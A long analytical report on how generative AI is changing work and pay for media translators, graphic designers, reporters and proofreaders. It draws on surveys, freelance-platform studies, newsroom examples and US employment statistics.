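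A general translator between English and French is in a worse position, because AI handles both languages and ordinary subjects well. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association, many of them in roughly that position, to answer a survey in November and December 2025, and 175 completed it. Most were experienced, and they most often described themselves as generalists. More agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29% were thinking of it, 53% were not, and the rest were undecided. People whom AI has hurt may be more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it, so the survey could overstate AI's effects on the whole membership.

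The Quebec survey also points to a problem with training. Beginners used to learn on simple texts, which machines now translate. Among the 48 respondents who could supervise a student placement, 27% were no longer willing to and another 21% were less willing than before. Post-editors need to recognise fluent sentences that mistranslate the original, a skill translators have generally learned by translating.

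Errors in machine output can reach the public when no competent post-editor checks it. In July 2025, viewers of an anime series on the streaming service Crunchyroll found the words "ChatGPT said" in the German subtitles. Crunchyroll said an outside supplier had used AI in breach of its contract. The company had to investigate the supplier, correct the subtitles and respond to paying subscribers.

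### What post-editing pays

In a hypothetical example, a translator works on 2,500 words a day at €0.10 a word and earns €250. If the client switches to post-editing at €0.05 a word, the translator earns €225 a day, even after increasing output by 80% to 4,500 words.

The general rule is:

words needed per day = old words per day × translation rate ÷ post-editing rate

At half the old rate, the translator has to handle 5,000 words a day to earn the same. If the machine draft is poor and the translator can handle only 3,500 words, the day's pay falls to €175. When clients pay by the word, the translator therefore bears the cost of a bad draft.

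Real rates are slightly better for translators than those in the example. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) gathered 176 valid responses on prices from freelance translators in Belgium between June and August 2024. Translation agencies, which pass on clients' work to freelancers, paid an average of about €0.10 a word for translation and about 40% less for post-editing. The table applies the survey's average agency rates for three language pairs to the speeds in the example.

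| Language pair | Translation rate | Pay for 2,500 words | Post-editing rate | Pay for 4,500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | €0.09 | €225 | €0.05 | €225 |
| French to Dutch | €0.09 | €225 | €0.05 | €225 |
| Dutch to French | €0.10 | €250 | €0.06 | €270 |

If the assumed speeds are right, Belgian post-editors earn about as much per day as translators, or a little more. But the average per-word rates are rounded to the nearest cent, so a rate of €0.05 could mean anything from €202 to €248 for the 4,500 words. Each average is also based on between 5 and 25 people.

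Most of the uncertainty is about how fast a translator can correct a draft. If correcting takes 30% less time than translating, the translator manages about 3,570 words a day rather than 4,500. At €0.05 a word, that earns €179, about a fifth less than the €225 for translating from English to French. A freelancer or a union branch can measure the speed by timing a few real assignments before agreeing to a rate.

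A good daily rate doesn't protect a translator's income without enough work to fill the week. In the illustrative case, a client with 12,500 words a week used to provide five days' work and €1,250. Post-editing the same text takes less than three days and brings in €625. The translator has to find other clients for the rest of the week, while other translators are looking for them too.

In the Belgian survey, 59 of the 81 freelancers who named the best way to price post-editing chose an hourly rate. Agencies usually paid by the word, and respondents mentioned an hourly rate with an agency only nine times. Agencies also commonly pay less for sentences that resemble ones already in a translation memory, which lowers the effective rate further. Only 21% of respondents were satisfied with their income from post-editing for agencies, the lowest figure in the survey.

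A smaller group of translators keeps the gain by not telling clients about the software. In the survey, 60% said they never used machine translation without telling the client while charging the full translation rate, and 39% said they did so at least rarely. A translator who could post-edit 4,500 words a day and bill them at €0.10 each would earn €450. The same software can therefore nearly double a translator's daily income or cut it, depending on whether the client knows about it. This advantage is unlikely to last, because clients are learning fast and can get the machine draft themselves.

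These rates may not be typical of media workers. Only three respondents listed editorial work as a specialism and only four listed subtitling, while 56 listed law. Girletti and Lefer found their respondents through a professional association and social media. The respondents averaged 16.5 years' experience, so newcomers probably earn less. The answers date from the summer of 2024, which makes them older than the publication date suggests.

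Post-editing made up less than half of most translators' work when researchers last measured it. Half of the Belgian respondents offered it, and it made up 27% of their workload on average. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2025 UK survey in which the average was 23.5% and nearly a fifth of translators spent more than half of their working time on post-editing. Translators in that survey who did more post-editing tended to see their pay as less fair.

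### Graphic designers

In the media, designers illustrate stories, adapt images to different formats, lay out routine pages, design covers and special pages, and draw information graphics such as charts and maps. AI does best at the most generic of these tasks. An editor who needs a picture for an article about pensions can generate a usable illustration of a piggy bank in seconds, where the paper might once have bought a stock image or paid an illustrator. Software can also extend the background of a square photograph to make a wide banner. Filling page templates was partly automatic well before generative AI.

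There is less evidence on how far newsrooms have adopted AI than there is for the other three jobs. In the UK survey, 6% of journalists used AI to generate still images at least once a month, and few used it for page layout. Most journalists never do these specialist tasks, so the low figures are weak evidence about designers. The same survey found that journalists who worked on graphics, cartoons, illustrations or animation used AI more often than others, while those who worked on photographs used it less.

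Newsroom rules help explain the difference. The New York Times has promised not to generate images that represent real events. In an earlier six-country survey cited by the Reuters Institute, 74% of people did not support creating a realistic image when no photograph exists. Such rules protect photographers but not illustrators, because a drawing of a piggy bank, for example, isn't presented as a record of a real event.

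Reuters uses an AI system called LAMP to match each story with suitable images, video and related items, which people used to do by hand. Ramachandran says the journalist is still responsible for the final package. LAMP saves search time but doesn't generate pictures.

Information graphics are harder to hand over to AI because a chart has to match its data. An image generator draws a picture of a chart and can make the bar for 40% almost as long as the bar for 50%, with no visible sign of error. A language model can avoid this by writing a short program that plots the figures from a spreadsheet, so a standard bar chart no longer needs a designer. The designer's judgement still matters when the obvious chart would mislead. A map of crimes by district, for example, mostly shows where the most people live, and someone has to notice that and ask for crimes per 1,000 residents.

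People still design newspaper pages because a front page changes several times on a busy evening as stories come in, and the designer and editor argue about which story should dominate. Software can produce ten layouts in a minute, but the editor still has to choose, and a designer who knows the paper narrows the choice quickly. Papers whose pages rarely vary have much less need for a designer's help.

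In the United States, copyright covers only what a human author contributes. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that a prompt alone generally doesn't make the user an author, so a publisher that generates an image this way generally can't stop a competitor from copying it. This hardly matters for a simple picture of a piggy bank, but it matters a lot for a book jacket, logo or cartoon character that the publisher hopes to license for years. An image generator may also imitate somebody else's protected work, and the owner may then sue the publisher. A designer can provide sketches and working files that show how the image was made, and can sign a contract that guarantees it is original.

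Even resizing an image can go wrong, as the Australian broadcaster Nine found in January 2024. Its graphics department resized an online photograph of a state MP, Georgie Purcell, for a news report, and the broadcast version showed the MP with an altered body and a bare midriff. Nine blamed automation in Photoshop, but Adobe, Photoshop's maker, replied that the changes would have needed a person's involvement and approval. Nobody at the station seems to have compared the new image with the original. Nine apologised publicly, and the story was reported around the world.

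### Reporters

Reporters spend part of their time transcribing interviews, summarising documents, rewriting press releases, and turning finished stories into headlines, newsletter items and social media posts. AI now does a good deal of this work at large news organisations. Transcription is the task most often given to AI, and about half of UK journalists used AI for it at least monthly in 2024.

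Reuters offers the clearest example of AI processing press releases. Its tool Fact Genie extracts the news from company statements and drafts alerts for financial clients. A 30-second delay on a central bank decision can cost traders significant sums, according to a Nieman Lab article quoted in *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026), so the agency has a strong reason to automate. Its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, told a London conference in March 2026 that the tool now writes headlines and some of the first "urgents", which are short early versions of a breaking story (reprinted in Roush, 2026).

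On the same panel, PA's editor said the British agency would not let AI skim a set of press releases and write a summary, while Galloni replied that Reuters does this, according to Press Gazette's *News agency bosses Reuters and PA explain differing red line*. The two agencies have access to much the same technology. Their customers partly explain the different decisions, since Reuters sells speed to financial traders. A ministry that wants to predict which tasks AI will take over should therefore look at what a publisher's customers pay for as well as what the software can do.

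Some newsrooms also use AI to draft text. Reuters has a tool that writes the first draft of a story from a press release and an interview transcript, according to Digiday. Another Reuters tool, LEON, suggests headlines (Gupta, 2025, *From lab to newsroom*). At the New York Times, a tool called Echo drafts search headlines, social media copy and one-sentence summaries of the paper's own articles, and editors then revise the drafts, according to *Inside The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit* (2025) from IRE, an American association of investigative journalists.

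A tool that does a task in seconds doesn't necessarily save much labour. By Ramachandran's figures, 33% of major Reuters stories carried bullet-point summaries before the agency introduced its summary tool, and 94% do now. So out of every 100 major stories, people wrote summaries for at most 33, and about 61 summaries are new. If writing a summary took six minutes and checking one takes two, the 33 old summaries needed 198 minutes and the 94 current ones need 188. These times are invented, but the real ones could easily produce a similar result, with clients getting nearly three times as many summaries and the newsroom spending about as long on them as before.

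AI does some work that no reporter did before. In July 2025, Reuters launched Super Summaries, which reports on company earnings and has added more than 3,600 companies to the agency's coverage. In an investigation into the fall of Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, AI turned 20,000 pages of photographed documents into searchable text, which reporters used to help expose a mass grave, according to a Reuters statement on Talking Biz News. No reporter lost an assignment to either project, although Reuters might otherwise have hired someone to do part of the earnings work.

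In the UK survey, journalists who used AI more often were more likely to feel that they spent too much time on low-level tasks, and they were no more satisfied with the time they had for complex and creative work. Those who never used AI were the most satisfied. These findings do not support the promise publishers often make, and Ramachandran makes for Reuters, that time saved on routine tasks will go into better reporting. The survey asked each person only once, so it can't show whether people with the most drudgery turned to AI for relief or whether writing prompts and checking results has become a new kind of drudgery. Either way, unions have good reason to ask publishers to put the promise in writing and specify how many hours will go to reporting.

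Reporters still find sources, attend events and verify claims. A source who could lose a job by talking wants to know who will protect their identity, and a reporter can go to prison for refusing to name them. Someone also has to sit in the courtroom or go to the flood, because the software has no text to process until a person records what happened. Charlie Beckett, who runs the JournalismAI project at the London School of Economics, told Reuters that journalists talk about using AI to think of different ways to do a story and other voices to include in it.

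Readers also resist articles that no person has worked on. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries, including Argentina and Japan. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, although 38% had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% a year earlier. Survey answers are an imperfect guide to what readers will tolerate in practice. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news in the past week. Readers seem likely to accept small AI additions to an article, such as summaries, well before they accept an article made entirely by AI.

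In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which didn't exist. The list credited invented titles to real authors, including Isabel Allende. A freelancer had used AI to compile it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made pages to newspapers, and hadn't checked the result. King Features stopped working with the freelancer. The Sun-Times removed the section containing the list from its digital edition and didn't charge subscribers for it.

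### How accurate AI is on news

Whether reporters and proofreaders keep the job of verifying depends largely on how often AI gets the news wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the largest test so far in October 2025. Radiodays Europe reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists then judged more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

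An EBU-BBC report found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI-generated answers. 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*).

The 45% figure is often a poor guide to newsroom risk, because the test measured how well chatbots find and explain the news to the public. A reporter who asks for a summary of a press release supplies the source, which removes most of the sourcing problems, so the 20% figure is more relevant. Even that probably overstates errors in summaries, because the software doesn't have to search for the facts. But the test is directly relevant to a reporter who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true.

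Accuracy has also been improving. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test on its own journalism to 37% in the later round, according to the EBU and BBC. All of these results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed.

Tests from 2026 are more favourable but still mixed. In August the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Every chatbot caught the false premise in a question asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic Kyiv monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots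 beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

Two days earlier, Full Fact (2026) had published a less favorable result. Several chatbots repeated misinformation when its staff asked about fake images and false claims circulating online. The results may differ because journalists around the world had covered the shelling of the monastery, which gave the chatbots plenty of reliable reporting to draw on, while there is little or none about a fake picture that appeared the night before. But Full Fact's staff also got wrong answers after publishing their own corrections, so chatbots don't always use a good source when one exists.

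In its longer test of 22 questions, Full Fact found that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. However, it also found outdated figures, missing caveats and answers that changed from one day to the next. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) similarly describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. These errors are harder for an editor to spot than an invented book, because each sentence may be true.

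Publishers still need people to catch the remaining errors, though not very many. If a desk publishes 700 AI-drafted items a week and 2% contain a serious mistake, 14 faulty items go out every week unless someone checks them first. Reading all 700 at ten minutes each takes 117 hours, the work of between three and four full-time people. An error rate of 1% would require just as many checkers, since nobody knows in advance which items are wrong. Checkers' jobs are therefore safer than one would expect from falling error rates, until a publisher decides to accept the mistakes.

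## What has happened to freelance work

A publisher that needs fewer proofreaders can drop its freelancers first, because it usually owes them no notice or redundancy pay. Few statistics record such losses. The clearest measurements come from online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Every job post there is dated and lists the skills the client wants, so researchers can count how many clients asked for a proofreader in a given week.

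Effects also appear early on freelance platforms. A client who finds that ChatGPT writes passable product descriptions can stop posting those jobs the same day. Staff employment adjusts more slowly, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, because contracts are rigid and AI can't yet do the full mix of tasks in a staff job, such as meetings and dealing with clients.

### How to read a 21% fall

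*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) reports that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive jobs (data entry, audio and video work) within eight months of ChatGPT's release. This doesn't mean that 21% of writing and coding jobs disappeared.

Suppose that manual posts go from 100 to 90 over the period and writing posts go from 100 to about 71. ChatGPT could do little of the manual work, so the 10% fall there stands for everything else that was going on, such as a weaker economy. If writing had followed the same path, it would also have ended at 90. It ended at 71, which is 21% less than 90. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and in this form the calculation is:

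relative change = (writing after ÷ writing before) ÷ (manual after ÷ manual before) − 1

With the numbers above, 0.71 ÷ 0.90 − 1 = −0.21. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the division into the subtraction the method is named after.

Researchers using this method assume that the two kinds of work would have changed by the same percentage if ChatGPT had never come out. They can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two moved together before the release, and they lose confidence in the result if they didn't.

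A relative fall also doesn't show how much the number of writing posts changed. If writing posts had stayed at 100 while manual posts rose from 100 to 127, the estimate would still be −21%, although writers would have had as much work as before. If AI also replaced some data entry, which is part of the comparison group, then that group shrank too, and the true effect on writing is larger than the estimate.

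### The first months after ChatGPT

Demirci and colleagues collected about 1.4 million job posts from one large, unnamed platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills that clients tended to request together, which put proofreading in the writing group. They excluded translation because tools such as Google Translate had already changed the demand for it. For design, they measured the change from the 2022 release of image generators such as Midjourney and found a 17% relative fall in posts for image work as a whole.

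Their summary figures make it possible to see both halves of each comparison:

| Type of work | Posts afterwards, per 100 before | Manual posts afterwards, per 100 before | Published relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 61 | 88 | 30% |
| Software, apps and websites | 70 | 88 | 21% |
| Graphic design | 70 | 86 | 18% |

The figure for graphic design is much less reliable than the one for writing. Demirci and colleagues average over countries and weeks, so a week in a country with a handful of posts counts as much as a week in the United States. If every post counts equally, design's share of the posts in the sample rose by about 10% after the image generators came out, from 22.2% to 24.3%, while the combined share of the three manual types rose by about 11%. Design therefore barely fell relative to manual work. The same check on writing gives a relative fall of 29%, close to the published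 30%.

Job posts overstate the amount of paid work affected, because as few as a quarter of the posts on this platform led to a hire. In their final article, published in 2025, Demirci and colleagues added that the fall in posts had increased competition among freelancers.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared those who offered writing, proofreading or copy-editing with those in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT came out, the writers and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in the less affected occupations. The same comparison for designers, image editors and artists, after image generators came out, showed falls of 2.1% in monthly jobs and 5.2% in earnings.

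These numbers look small beside a 30% fall in posts, partly because the average includes many freelancers who get no job in a typical month. In the same data, the chance that a writer or proofreader started at least one new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth. The data cover only five months after ChatGPT's release. They also leave out freelancers who had given up and no longer had an active profile in April 2023, so the real losses were probably larger.

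Researchers disagree about whether demand for design work fell in this early period. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, also used difference-in-differences and found lower demand for text and coding work. But they found no such fall for image work, as *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes, presumably because image generators were still narrow tools. Given this disagreement and the weighting problem above, the early evidence of lost design work is weak.

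### Short jobs and standard texts

In the most detailed study, *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues sorted more than three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups by skill. Using GPT-4o and their own checks, they labelled each group by what ChatGPT could do when it first came out. In 12 groups, mostly writing and translation, a non-expert could use it to do the job about as well as a freelancer. In 59 it could at least halve the time an expert needed, and in 45 it made little difference.

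Posts in the 12 replaceable groups fell by 24% relative to the 45 unaffected ones. Most of that gap comes from growth in the unaffected groups, where posts rose by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues put the absolute fall in the replaceable groups at 7% by adding the two percentages. They should be multiplied, and 1.17 × 0.76 is 0.89, so a fall of about 11% is more accurate. Either way, writers on this platform in 2023 faced a modest loss of posts while the rest of the market grew.

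Applicants per post rose by about 22% relative to the unaffected groups. Clients' stated budgets fell by about 12%, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

Job posts fell most for short, standard texts. Those for "About us" pages dropped by 59% and those for property descriptions by 52%, while those for blog writing, a far bigger group, dropped by 20%. There was no significant fall in posts for fiction writing, editing or explainer video scripts. Figures for individual groups are less reliable than the overall estimate, because some groups were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT.

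How long the client expected the job to last mattered as well:

| Expected length of the job | Relative fall in replaceable groups |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | 25% |
| 3–9 weeks | 13% |
| 9–18 weeks | 11% |
| 18–52 weeks | 6% |

Only the first of these declines is statistically significant. A short job is usually a single, well-described task that a client can paste into a chatbot. A job of several months tends to involve knowing the client's business, and the client has more to lose if it goes wrong.

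Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report in their review that demand for writing and translation fell by 20–50%, the same range as in this study. Del Rio-Chanona is an author of both, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

### Translators

Posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23% in the same data. Demand held up better for less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, which ChatGPT handled less well at the time. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao and colleagues, 2023) compared translators with web developers on a freelance platform. According to Teutloff and colleagues, it found that translators got fewer jobs and lower pay, while web developers may have earned more. Because the platform limited data collection, Qiao and colleagues could not count all the translation posts, so the study shows what happened to individual translators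 but not to the size of the market.

Machine translation had been taking work from translators for years before generative AI. Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) studied how translators fared after Google introduced its machine translation. Hui and colleagues cite the study as finding an average reduction of 4.8%, with the largest losses in tasks with analytical elements. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, looked beyond freelance platforms. They compared local labour markets in the United States with different rates of Google Translate use, and found that a one-point rise in use was associated with about 0.7 points less growth in translators' employment. They estimated that the country would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023.

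That estimate helps explain how an occupation can grow and still lose work to machines. The number of US interpreters and translators rose after 2010, but by less than it would have without translation software. A translator who could not find a first client in 2019 may have been one of the losses, but would not appear in the statistics as one. The estimate also predates most of the effect of chatbots, which translate better than the tools of the 2010s.

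### Experience gave little protection

Hui and colleagues found that a strong record did not protect freelancers on Upwork. They looked at past earnings, number of jobs, success rate, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and none of these reduced the damage. There was some evidence that the top freelancers lost more than others, possibly because they charged more per job and did not cut their prices much after ChatGPT came out, so clients had more to gain by replacing them.

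Teutloff and colleagues found much the same in clients' job posts. In the replaceable groups, posts for experienced freelancers fell by 26% and posts for novices by 17%, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Demand for novices also fell in the groups where AI helps an expert work faster, probably because clients could now do the simpler parts of such jobs themselves.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. They built a model to predict each freelancer's number of contracts from their profile and price, and measured how much each factor contributed to the prediction. Then they compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT. In the most exposed occupations, experience, credentials and reputation together became about 7.8% less important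 than in a fully unexposed one. Price became 1.1% more important, and work shifted towards cheaper freelancers. These changes were still growing at the end of the period.

These shifts are modest, and the study misses everyone who had closed their account before March 2026. They are still bad news for a proofreader whose main selling point is twenty years of good reviews, because a client who believes that ChatGPT will bring any freelancer's work up to the same standard has less reason to pay for a better freelancer.

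Moving to a different kind of work protects freelancers better than having a stronger record in the same work. In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Stephany (2026) describes freelancers with standard skills losing out while those with complex expertise adapt. Teutloff and colleagues cite a similar result for designers on a crowdsourcing site, where weaker designers left after image generators arrived and stronger ones moved to more complex tasks. Designers can make that move more easily than proofreaders, whose job has fewer complex tasks.

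### What the newer data show

The data in the three main studies end in April, July and September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Their estimates are best read as the size of the initial effect, when clients had only begun to try models far weaker than today's.

The main newer source is Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. All of them work for OpenAI or Upwork, and both companies would rather show that AI changes freelance work than that it destroys it. But the figures they publish are bad news for writers. Posts for content writing, such as blogs and marketing copy, fell more than twice as fast between early 2023 and early 2025 as Upwork posts overall. The decline has continued since:

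| Upwork category | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

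These are shares of all posts and have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change AI caused. They do suggest that, within visual work, illustration is shrinking, layout and presentation work is roughly steady, and video is growing. A freelance magazine designer who can also edit video has better prospects than an illustrator who can't.

Clients who ask for AI skills, AI tools, or someone to improve AI output set fixed budgets about 52% higher than those in other posts in the same category and month. The hourly rates they offer are only about 1.5% higher, so freelancers who learn the tools seem to get longer jobs but hardly any more pay per hour.

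Evidence from spending records is worse for freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a US company that handles businesses' card payments and bills and employs Stevens. Among firms that were buying from freelance marketplaces in early 2022, the share of all spending that went to seven such sites fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work through the sites in spring 2022 bought none three years later.

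Some of that fall would have happened without AI. Stevens chose firms that were buying freelance work in 2022, and some would have finished their projects and stopped by 2025 anyway. The heaviest buyers had been spending even more in late 2021, so their decline may have begun before ChatGPT. Stevens estimates that these buyers added only 3 cents of AI spending for every dollar they stopped spending on the marketplaces. That figure leaves out the time their own staff now spend on prompts and corrections, so the true saving is smaller.

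Clients who draft with AI may still hire freelancers to correct the result. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this makes freelancers less skilled as well as poorer. Freelancers learn mainly by doing paid work, and a writer who used to practise on articles now corrects AI drafts for less money, just as translators moved to post-editing. Rajpal expects AI to take over much of the correcting too, which would leave these writers without their old craft or a new one. The argument is plausible, but this position paper draws on other studies and unfinished interviews with freelancers and doesn't measure any loss of skill. Freelancers also use AI for their own drafts, as *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes in Bangladesh, and they may learn something from that.

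### Could something else explain the falls?

Some of the missing work may have moved off the platforms. A client who finds a good illustrator on Upwork can pay them directly the next time, and this would look like a lost job in the data. Hui and colleagues could not see work outside Upwork. They cite research which found that few freelancers use several platforms and that clients rarely swap online hiring for offline hiring, but it dates from 2017. The timing and pattern of the losses are a stronger argument against this explanation, because a move off the platforms would have to start suddenly in late 2022 and affect writing much more than data entry. Teutloff and colleagues also found that visits to their platform stayed about level around ChatGPT's release. Off-platform work is a bigger concern for Stevens's figures, which have no comparable group of unaffected work and run about two years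 longer.

Demand for online freelancers also boomed during the pandemic and may simply have returned to normal. Difference-in-differences removes a decline that affects all kinds of work equally, but not one that affects writing more, for instance because shops that had rushed online in 2020 no longer needed so many product descriptions. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises the same doubt about timing.

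The freelance studies give fairly good evidence that the decline was not just a slow return to normal after the pandemic. Hui et al. and Teutloff et al. both found that the exposed and comparison groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT. Teutloff et al. then reran their calculation on the earlier data alone, as if ChatGPT had come out on 30 May 2022, and found no effect. A slow return to normal should have shown up in that test. Demirci et al. also found that job posts fell most for the kinds of work that people most often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT".

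The most serious objection to applying the platform estimates to media workers is that platform jobs are unlike theirs. A newspaper's regular freelance cartoonist or book critic works with an editor who knows them, and readers may know their name. Editors rarely commission such work by advertising to strangers. The falls on the platforms were largest for "About us" pages and jobs of under three weeks, so the 20–30% estimates probably overstate what regular contributors lost in 2023. The estimates fit better for one-off proofreading, generic illustrations and quick translations. Platform data also don't capture cuts to freelance budgets that follow from lost advertising or search traffic, and these cuts may hurt a critic more than direct competition from chatbots.

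A union branch can get a more accurate picture from a publisher's own records. Suppose a magazine bought 200 illustrations and 100 news photographs in 2022, then 130 illustrations and 90 photographs in 2025. Illustrations fell to 65% of their 2022 level and photographs to 90%. Since 0.65 ÷ 0.90 is 0.72, illustrations fell by 28% relative to photographs. If both had fallen by the same percentage, a smaller budget would be the more likely cause. A single redesign can distort the result for one publisher, so comparing several titles over several years gives much stronger evidence.

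### What freelancers say they have lost

Surveys cover book translators and illustrators who are missing from the data from freelance platforms. The Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of those who replied, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators said it had reduced the value of their income.

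Only 787 of more than 12,000 members replied, and people who have lost work have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about AI. If translators who had lost work were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 22%, not 36%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 16%. The same corrections would reduce the illustrators' 26% to about 15% and 10%. Even 10% would be a substantial loss for a year in which the tools were still new.

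Other biases could push the figures up or down. Freelancers often don't know why a client stopped sending work, and some will blame AI for a publisher's ordinary cuts. But a union's survey misses people who have left the trade, who may have lost the most. The figures also don't distinguish an illustrator who lost one book cover from one who lost half a year's income.

A union that plans its own survey can avoid much of this by first asking members for the number of commissions and the total fees on their invoices for 2022 and for the latest full year, separately for each kind of work. It can then ask what they think caused any change. Sending the questions to a few hundred randomly chosen members, and phoning those who don't answer, would give more reliable figures than an open invitation to everyone.

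## How many staff jobs have gone

Staff jobs are better documented than freelance work, but nobody keeps a full count of media staff jobs lost to AI. An estimate has to combine official employment statistics, trackers of announced layoffs, employers' stated reasons for cuts, and surveys of news managers. The official statistics cover by far the most jobs, but they don't record why a job disappeared.

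### The official counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys US employers every year and publishes the number of payroll jobs in each of about 830 occupations. Its job profiles also include an estimate of the self-employed, so the same occupation can have two totals. For 2024, the bureau estimated that there were 49,300 reporters including the self-employed and 41,550 without them. Comparing an earlier total that includes the self-employed with a later one that leaves them out would overstate job losses.

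Each row of the table uses the same kind of total for both years. The latest proofreader count comes from *Proofreaders and Copy Markers Salary* on Wagedex, a website that republishes the Bureau's pay data and also lists the newest projections for reporters and designers. The 2024 total for designers comes from O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*, which gives national figures next to the state's.

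| Occupation | Who is in the total | Earlier count | Latest count | Change | Projection, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders | Payroll only | 5,490 (2023) | 4,580 (2025) | −17% | −4.0% (all office jobs) |
| Reporters | Payroll only | 45,020 (2023) | 41,550 (2024) | −8% | −5.9% |
| Interpreters and translators | Payroll and self-employed | 78,300 (2023) | 73,900 (2025) | −6% | +2% |
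| Graphic designers | Payroll and self-employed | about 265,000 (2021) | 265,900 (2024) | almost none | −1.7% |

Using 2023 rather than 2022 as the baseline probably makes little difference, since few employers had changed their staffing within months of ChatGPT's release. A bigger problem is that the Bureau bases each year's estimate on about three years of payroll survey responses, so a sudden fall in jobs takes time to show up in full.

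Proofreaders have lost the largest share of their jobs, but most of the decline came before generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 25,310 proofreaders on US payrolls, and its May 2011 edition lists 11,270. The number then fell by about 5.8% a year to 5,490, a count that appears to date from May 2023. Since 2023 the number has fallen by about 8.7% a year.

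That looks like an effect of AI, but the estimates aren't precise enough to prove it. If the old rate of decline had continued, about 4,870 proofreaders would have been left in 2025, only 290 more than the reported number. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a standard error of 4.6%, or about 250 jobs, for the figure of 5,490, and the 2025 number also has a sampling error.

These totals leave out self-employed proofreaders. Data USA's *Proofreaders & copy markers*, which counts workers rather than payroll jobs, lists 9,397 proofreaders in 2024, about twice the payroll number. This is 13.9% fewer than in 2014. The site labels the decline an annual rate, but it covers the whole ten years. Payroll proofreading jobs halved between 2011 and 2023, so much of the work seems to have moved from staff to freelancers.

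According to Slator, 32% of the 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023 were self-employed, or about 25,100 people. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 28% of 73,900, or about 20,700. The number of employees was therefore about 53,200 in both years, and the whole loss of 4,400 was among the self-employed. Rounding could shift each of these figures by up to 400, and estimates of self-employment are less reliable than payroll counts. Still, the pattern fits the evidence from freelance platforms, and it suggests that a ministry tracking only payrolls would have missed the decline.

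Reporters lost 8% of their payroll jobs between the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* and the 2024 count. The Bureau has also lowered its ten-year forecast for reporters, from a 4% fall in jobs with 4,100 openings a year to a 5.9% fall with 3,400 openings a year.

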